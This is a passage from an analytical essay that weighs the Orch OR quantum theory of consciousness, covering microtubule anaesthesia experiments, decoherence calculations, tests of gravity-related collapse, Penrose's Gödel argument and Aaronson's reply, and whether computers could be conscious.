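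Li, You and Martyn (2025) did use separate groups, in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*. They gave 12 mice epothilone D, a close relative of the rat drug, every day for two weeks, and gave 12 others salt water. The concentration of isoflurane at which half the animals lost their righting reflex was 0.75 per cent with the drug and 0.97 per cent without it. The drug had made the mice easier to anaesthetise, the opposite of the result in rats. Paclitaxel, another microtubule stabiliser, slightly raised the concentration needed, from 0.98 to 1.05 per cent. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a mostly critical review, state that the mouse study "broadly replicated" the rat finding. This is true only in the sense that these drugs change sensitivity to isoflurane. Orch OR predicts that stabilisers delay anaesthesia, which epothilone D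 did not do in the mice.

Isoflurane has other targets. Kanaya (2025) found that changing a single amino acid in RyR1, a calcium channel inside cells, removed the channel's response to isoflurane, and that mice with an insensitive channel resisted the anaesthetic.

The animal studies make it plausible that microtubules contribute to anaesthesia, and so perhaps to consciousness. They cannot show that the contribution is quantum mechanical, or how long a superposition lasts and what ends it. Microtubules carry supplies to synapses, and Khan and colleagues accept that disrupting this transport could affect consciousness in an entirely classical way.

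### Quantum effects in warm microtubules

All proteins depend on quantum mechanics for their chemical bonds, just as water does. Hameroff's theory also requires many tubulins to share a superposition of shapes.

In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2023), Kalra, Benny and colleagues, including Hameroff and Penrose, measured how far the energy of ultraviolet light travels through microtubules in a test tube. Tryptophan, one of the amino acids in tubulin, absorbs ultraviolet light and then glows. The researchers attached varying amounts of a dye that drains this energy, and calculated the distance from the fading of the glow. The energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres, nearly the length of a tubulin. A simulation in which the energy hops at random between amino acids gave only 1.1 to 1.5 nanometres. Two anaesthetics shortened the measured distance, etomidate to 5.6 nanometres and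 isoflurane to 5.8.

Ma and Wang think coherent quantum motion explains the long distance more naturally than hopping does. Kalra and colleagues themselves suggested more ordinary reasons for the mismatch, such as amino acids so close together that the simulation's approximations fail. They also thought it unlikely that living things use this energy transfer, and there is very little ultraviolet light inside a skull. The experiment supports only a weak form of the claim that microtubules show quantum effects when warm. The excitation belongs to electrons in amino acids, not to the shapes of whole proteins, and it lasts about ten billionths of a second.

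The same applies to superradiance, in which many molecules share an excitation and give off light faster than each would alone. Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, calculated that more than 100,000 tryptophans in microtubule structures could do this together. Wiest and Puniani (2025), in *Conscious active inference II*, regard the evidence for superradiance as "decisive" proof that microtubules support collective quantum effects at room temperature. They may be right, but a superradiant state is short-lived because it gives up its energy quickly. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, a 2026 paper, proposes measuring the light from microtubules again with isoflurane, propofol and xenon present. If clinical doses did not change the light, the supposed link between superradiance and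 anaesthesia would fail.

Wiest also cites Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group, which stimulated resonances of microtubules in cultured neurons and reported that this changed the voltage across the cell membrane. If other laboratories confirm the result, it will support Hameroff's claim that microtubules affect neuronal firing. But a resonance, such as that of a guitar string, need not be quantum mechanical.

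The most dramatic evidence on Wiest's list comes from brain scans. Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez reported magnetic resonance signals in time with the heartbeat and attributed them to entanglement. Entangled quantum systems have a joint state but no separate states. Critics suspect that ordinary pulsation of the brain caused the signals, and Ma and Wang knew of no independent replication by April 2026. Even if entanglement did produce the signals, the scans could not identify microtubules as the source, because they detect hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water.

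None of these experiments included the more direct test Hameroff proposed in 1998, which was to look for quantum correlations between separated tubulins, first in one microtubule and then in different neurons.

### How long a superposition would last

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, names Scott among several scientists who had guessed that the surroundings would quickly destroy any large superposition in the brain. Tegmark, a physicist, calculated how quickly. He pictured a kink, a reversal of electrical polarity that travels along a microtubule, in a superposition of two positions at least 24 nanometres apart. A nearby ion feels a different force from each position, so its motion soon carries a record of where the kink is, and the interference disappears. The time this takes is roughly

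τ ≈ a³√(mkT) / (gNq²s)

In this formula, a is the distance to the ion, m is the ion's mass, kT is the thermal energy, g is the constant in Coulomb's law of electric force, N is the number of charges in the kink (about 1,000), q is the charge of one electron, and s is the separation between the two positions. The formula gives about 10⁻¹³ seconds. A 25-millisecond conscious moment is more than a hundred billion times longer.

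In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied that nobody had proposed such a model. In Orch OR each nucleus shifts only by its own width, about ten million times less than 24 nanometres. Since s is in the denominator, this correction alone lengthens the time ten-million-fold. They also replaced the charge of the kink with the much weaker field of tubulin's partly cancelling charges, and allowed for the surrounding water, which reduces electric forces. These changes gave a time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, still at least 250 times too short. To close the gap, they supposed that actin gel and ordered water keep disturbances ten times further away, which gave 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds.

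The correction to the separation is fair, because Tegmark had tested the wrong superposition. The case for the protective gel is weaker, because Hagan and colleagues cited evidence that water near protein surfaces is ordered but only conjectured that this isolates whole bundles of microtubules.

Another problem with the reply is that its formula uses the electrical properties of one tubulin, but the theory needs 2 × 10¹⁰ of them in a joint superposition. In Tegmark's model, each ion weakens the interference by a factor of e^(−t²/2τ²). If every tubulin has its own nearest ion, these factors multiply, and the superposition's lifetime is divided by about 140,000, the square root of the number of tubulins. A lifetime of 10⁻⁴ seconds then becomes less than a nanosecond, and the most optimistic figure, a tenth of a second, becomes less than a microsecond. Hagan and colleagues suggested that microtubules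 might correct errors as quantum computers do, which could change this rough estimate, but they did not calculate by how much.

They also objected that Tegmark's formula gives shorter lifetimes at lower temperatures, whereas real quantum devices work better in the cold. They acknowledged that their own version has the same defect, and *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004) argues that their criticism assumes the wrong temperature range. Wiest adds that Tegmark assumed thermal equilibrium, and a living thing in thermal equilibrium would be dead. Cells do use a constant supply of energy, as does a laser, which stays coherent at room temperature. But being far from equilibrium doesn't guarantee coherence, since a candle flame is also far from equilibrium and its light isn't coherent.

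Since 2014 Hameroff and Penrose have allowed for shorter-lived superpositions. According to Ma and Wang, the theory now allows collapses after only 10⁻⁷ seconds, to match the fast resonances that Bandyopadhyay's group reported. Slower brain rhythms would arise as beats, just as vibrations of 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 cycles a second together swell and fade 40 times a second. But for collapses this fast, Penrose's formula requires about 10¹⁵ tubulins. By the same square-root estimate, a superposition that size would last a few picoseconds without the gel.

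### Gravity, collapse and experience

Physicists have tested gravity-related collapse without involving the brain. Lajos Diósi had proposed a model with essentially the same collapse time as Penrose's. In this model, collapse constantly gives particles small random kicks, which make charged particles emit radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation with a germanium detector in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, under 1.4 kilometres of rock that blocks most cosmic rays. In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (2021), they reported 576 photons over about two months. They had expected 506 from ordinary radioactivity, while the simplest version of the model predicted tens of thousands.

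The model remains viable only if it smears each particle's mass over at least 0.05 nanometres, about ten times the natural value for nuclei in the crystal. That would undermine Orch OR as Hameroff described it, because moving a nucleus by its own width, which is far smaller than the smear, would barely change the gravitational field. With the formula that Hagan and colleagues give for overlapping spheres, the energy per tubulin falls by a factor of about 2 × 10¹³. A 25-millisecond moment would then take about 4 × 10²³ tubulins, 40,000 times the 10¹⁹ that Hameroff estimates are in a brain.

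Penrose never specified how the collapse unfolds, and he maintains that it need not produce radiation. The experiment therefore counts against Diósi's simplest model but neither supports nor refutes Penrose's rule. It has no bearing on whether microtubules matter to consciousness or show quantum effects. A more direct test would put a small crystal into a superposition and see whether it collapses in the time Penrose's rule predicts. In 1998 Hameroff reported that Penrose and the physicist Anton Zeilinger had begun to discuss such a test.

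Even a successful test would not show that a collapse involves any experience. For that link, Hameroff relies on panpsychism, and places the precursors of experience in spacetime itself, at scales far smaller than an atom. Ma and Wang ask which collapse would correspond to the redness of red, and the theory has no rule for deciding this. Wiest and Puniani describe collapses in non-living matter as "proto-conscious", and say that living things arrange these events into something richer. On that account, a brain differs from a stone in its organisation, which is also where Scott looked for the difference.

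## Whether a classical computer could be conscious on each view

If the brain works by classical physics, it is tempting to conclude that an ordinary computer could be conscious. That conclusion takes three premises.

1. Classical physics is enough to account for the mind.
2. A digital computer can simulate any classical process closely enough.
3. A close enough simulation of a conscious brain is itself conscious.

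Scott's case supports only the first. The abstract of Scott's *On quantum theories of the mind* doesn't mention computers. One can accept his account of thresholds and cell assemblies and still deny that any computer could be conscious.

### Simulating a brain

The premise that computers can simulate classical processes is fairly safe. To simulate the model neuron, a computer repeatedly multiplies the rate of change of the excitation, v, by a short time step and adds the result to v. If v starts at 0.21, just above the threshold, and the step is one unit, v becomes 0.2117, then 0.2136, and eventually approaches 1.

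The computer does have to keep enough digits. If it kept only one decimal place, it would store both 0.19 and 0.21 as 0.2, where the rate is exactly zero, and the model neuron would neither fire nor return to rest. In a whole brain, even tiny rounding errors might grow until the simulation made different choices from the original. But the simulation would only need to behave as some brain might, just as a weather model produces realistic weather even though it can't predict rain in Tucson three months ahead.

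It is much harder to show that the simulation would be conscious. Scott's essay *How Smart is a Neuron?*, a review of a book by the neuroscientist Christof Koch, opens with ENIAC, an early electronic computer developed to meet the wartime need for artillery calculations. ENIAC could calculate where a shell would land without anything flying through the air. But a computer that simulates a pocket calculator really does add and subtract. The question is whether consciousness is more like arithmetic, which a simulation actually performs, or flight, which it only calculates.

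In a 2016 talk, *Can computers become conscious?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the usual argument that arithmetic could be enough for consciousness. Suppose someone replaced your neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. Your behaviour would never change, and it is hard to believe that one particular chip would end your consciousness. This is a good argument that consciousness doesn't require carbon, but a weaker one that a simulation could be conscious, because the chips would still exchange real electrical signals with each other and with your body, while a program only keeps track of numbers that represent those signals.

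Aaronson also listed puzzles for anyone who thinks the right computation is enough for consciousness. Would you be conscious if each person on Earth acted as one of your neurons and passed slips of paper to the others? Would a huge table listing your responses in every possible five-minute interaction be conscious? If a computer runs the same program three times and takes a majority vote to catch errors, are there three minds? He argued that anyone who claims to understand consciousness should be able to answer these puzzles, but he didn't claim that they refute the view.

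### What Scott might have thought of machine minds

Scott would probably have rejected the premise that a simulation is conscious. He compared consciousness to life, and a simulated bacterium doesn't digest anything. His stairway also has chemistry and living cells among its steps, and a computer running a model of a brain has no living cells. This fits the description by a reviewer on his book's page, who credited him with a case against "nonbiological functionalism" and said his account lets consciousness escape "the snares of both the computationalist as well as the spiritualist", though that description doesn't rule out every kind of machine.

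However, the equations Scott used for nerve fibres could also describe an electronic circuit. If nonlinear dynamics produces a mind, it is unclear why the material should matter. Scott could consistently have held that a circuit whose voltages follow the equations could have a mind, but that a program that only calculates them could not. Neither the reviews nor his abstract shows whether he drew that distinction.

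Igor Aleksander, an engineer at Imperial College London, was more explicit in the 1996 newspaper supplement that Robinson introduced. He described an artificial neural network called Magnus and asked what machinery a system would need to decide that it was conscious. His answer included vivid memories of sights and sounds, a representation of what the system could do to its surroundings, and language to express its inner activity.

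Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, argued against Aleksander on the same page. In the Turing test, a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation. Lanier pointed out that a computer could pass because it has become more like a person or because the person has become more like a computer. This is a sensible warning about judging by conversation, but it hardly applies to Aleksander, who was asking about internal machinery.

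### Hameroff on silicon, quantum computers and uploading

Hameroff argues that consciousness requires orchestrated collapse and that classical computers have none, so they are not conscious. The conclusion follows, but the first premise is Orch OR itself, which the experiments so far do little to support.

If Penrose is right, collapses happen in all matter, including computer chips. But Hameroff and Penrose (2014) reserve consciousness for "orchestrated" collapses, which end quantum computations in the brain's microtubules. A classical chip does no quantum computing, because its designers make every bit a reliable 0 or 1. Any collapses in it would therefore have nothing to do with the program.

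In Tam Hunt's April 2025 interview, *Stuart Hameroff on Pleasure, Evolution, Microtubules and Consciousness*, Hameroff doubted that silicon could ever be conscious "because you need quantum stuff". He said that organic carbon is different because it forms aromatic rings, which are flat rings of atoms that share electrons. He also thought it an insult to neurons to treat them as on-off switches. A paramecium, a single cell with no synapses, can swim, find food and find a mate. This is a fair complaint about crude models of neurons, but it is a reason to simulate them in more detail and doesn't show that simulation is impossible.

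Hameroff's argument about silicon is weak even on his own theory. In 1998 he listed trapped ions, electron spins and quantum dots among the possible bases for quantum computers, and none of these needs aromatic rings. Penrose's threshold depends on mass and distance, not on chemistry, so a silicon device with a large enough superposition ought to reach it.

The operators of most quantum computers would read out the answer long before the collapse that Hameroff's theory requires for consciousness. He estimates that an isolated atom would take a million years to collapse, so a thousand atoms in a joint superposition would take about a thousand years. Hameroff told Hunt that he was more optimistic about quantum computers made of self-assembling organic molecules, with helical arrangements of oscillating rings like those he sees in microtubules. He called running robots from existing quantum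 computers "a step", but did not think this necessarily made a quantum robot.

Hameroff expects language models to pass various Turing tests but says this will not make them conscious. In the same interview, he said he had changed his mind about philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave just like people but feel nothing. He used to think a being with ordinary synapses but no quantum activity in its microtubules might be one. Now he thinks zombies are impossible, because without feelings nothing would motivate them to act as we do.

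These two opinions are hard to reconcile. If behaviour like ours requires feelings, a machine that behaved fully like us would presumably have them. Hameroff could answer that a short conversation is only a small part of human behaviour. He also allowed that a zombie might be programmed, though "that seems like a lot of trouble", but AI companies have already put a lot of work into making machines that talk like people.

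Hameroff used to be more open to artificial minds. His web page *Orch OR* mentions that his 1987 book *Ultimate Computing* suggested "downloading consciousness into microtubule arrays". At the time he thought of microtubules as classical automata, so this would have meant moving a pattern of information into suitable hardware. Quantum states would complicate the transfer, because the no-cloning theorem rules out copying an unknown quantum state. As Aaronson explains, quantum teleportation can move such a state but destroys the original, so on Orch OR one might be able to move a mind but not back it up.

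Memories could be easier to copy. Hameroff suggested to Hunt that each of a neuron's billion tubulins could be in one of about 30 states, which would give each neuron about five billion classical bits.

### Why quantum does not mean non-computable

Hameroff told Hunt that, by Penrose's reasoning, the brain needed something quantum to supply a factor other than "algorithmic processing". But an algorithm can reproduce ordinary quantum processes, though it needs a great deal of memory to do so.

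The wave function of a particle that can be "here" or "there" has two numbers, called amplitudes. Each additional particle doubles the number of amplitudes, so n particles need 2ⁿ. For 50 particles that is about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, which would fill some 18 million gigabytes at 16 bytes each. For 300 it is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Simulating the 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins of a 25-millisecond conscious moment this way is therefore impossible in practice. The simulation is still computable, however, because each step is only multiplication and addition, and a task is non-computable only if no algorithm could do it with unlimited time and memory.

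Mapping Ignorance's *On the quantum theory of consciousness* objects to Orch OR on the grounds that a quantum computer has exactly the same computational power as a classical one, citing the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 work on quantum computers. This is true of what each can compute but not of how fast. In his 1998 paper, Hameroff mentions tasks "beyond the reach of classical computing" and cites Peter Shor, whose quantum algorithm finds the factors of large numbers far faster than any known classical method. A classical computer could also find them, but it might need longer than the age of the universe.

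Random collapse doesn't change this, since a classical computer can pick outcomes at random with the right probabilities. To claim that the brain does something no computation can, Penrose had to add that the outcome of an objective reduction is neither random nor produced by an algorithm. His formula t = ħ/E doesn't imply this, because it gives the time of the collapse, not its result. Hameroff told Hunt that "platonic values" embedded in the universe might influence the result, and he compared this to divine guidance, though he acknowledged that Penrose dislikes such terms. None of the microtubule experiments tests the idea.

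Hameroff doesn't need collapse to be noncomputable to deny that computers are conscious. He can say that simulating a collapse doesn't produce one, just as ENIAC's calculation of a shell's flight didn't make a shell fly. Penrose needs noncomputability for a stronger claim, which the 1996 supplement also reported, that computers can never even emulate human understanding.

### Gödel's theorem and Aaronson's reply

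Penrose's main argument for non-computability uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Let F be a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules that a computer could use to list theorems. Suppose F covers basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to construct a statement about whole numbers, G, that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it could also prove that such a proof exists. That is the opposite of G, so F would be inconsistent. F therefore does not prove G, which means that G is true.

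Penrose applied this to mathematicians:

1. Suppose that some algorithm produces all the mathematics that humans can see to be true. Call the corresponding formal system F.
2. Humans can see that F is consistent, so they can see that its statement G is true.
3. F cannot prove G, so the algorithm misses something that humans can see to be true, which contradicts the starting assumption.

Since the same reasoning would apply to any F, Penrose concluded that human understanding is not an algorithm. Hameroff gave Hunt a looser version, saying that theorems cannot prove themselves and need a mathematician to judge them. Gödel did not show this, and computers routinely check proofs.

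The doubtful step is the claim that humans can see that F is consistent. Aaronson replied that he can't simply see such things and has to "fumble around and use trial and error". He is very confident that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, and the usual axioms of set theory seem consistent to him as well, but he doesn't know whether they remain so when someone adds a certain very strong axiom about infinite sets. Gödel's theorem would not prevent a computer from using the same fallible process of guessing. Aaronson notes that Alan Turing gave essentially this answer when he proposed his test.

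This reply seems decisive, because even if human mathematics were consistent, the algorithm behind it might be too complicated for any human to verify, and then nobody could take Penrose's second step.

Penrose, who spoke just before Aaronson at the 2016 meeting, argued from evolution instead. He said that an algorithm specifically for mathematics would not have helped our ancestors survive, so natural selection must have given them a general capacity for understanding, which he held to be non-algorithmic. Aaronson answered that claims about what could not have evolved have a poor record in biology. Penrose's argument also leaves its main point unproved, since the general capacity might itself be an algorithm.

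AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, but this doesn't refute Penrose's Gödel argument. Given enough time, a computer could find any proof in a formal system by trying every string of symbols in turn, and Penrose never denied that. The new proofs make it harder to argue that difficult mathematics requires conscious understanding, but they don't show that the machines are conscious.

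Aaronson also doubted that non-computability would explain consciousness. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Aaronson remarked that a device able to do this would seem just as "robotic" as an ordinary computer.

### Disagreement without quantum theory

People who see no need for quantum theory in the brain still disagree about whether computers could be conscious. Among functionalist views, higher-order theories hold that a thought or sensation is conscious when one has a further thought about it, as the philosopher David Rosenthal explained in the 1996 supplement. That description doesn't require living cells, so a machine that represented its own internal states in the right way might be conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2025) names Hakwan Lau as perhaps the leading scientific defender of this approach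 and notes that Lau co-wrote a 2017 article about potentially conscious cars.

Schwitzgebel also reports that in 2023 a team of philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers found "no obvious technological barriers" to conscious AI on a wide range of mainstream theories. The team adopted the working assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness, so its conclusion can't support that assumption.

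In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories but would become more plausible if AI became more like a brain or a living thing. Seth's view resembles the one that Scott's reviewer attributed to Scott, and it does not require quantum coherence.

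Seth has to identify which feature of life matters. Aaronson complained that the philosopher John Searle's appeal to the brain's "biological causal powers" explained no more than attributing a sleeping pill's effect to its "sedative virtue". Seth is more specific, since he draws on autopoiesis, the process by which a living system continually produces and maintains itself. A program can run without doing this. But bacteria do it all the time, and few people think they are conscious.
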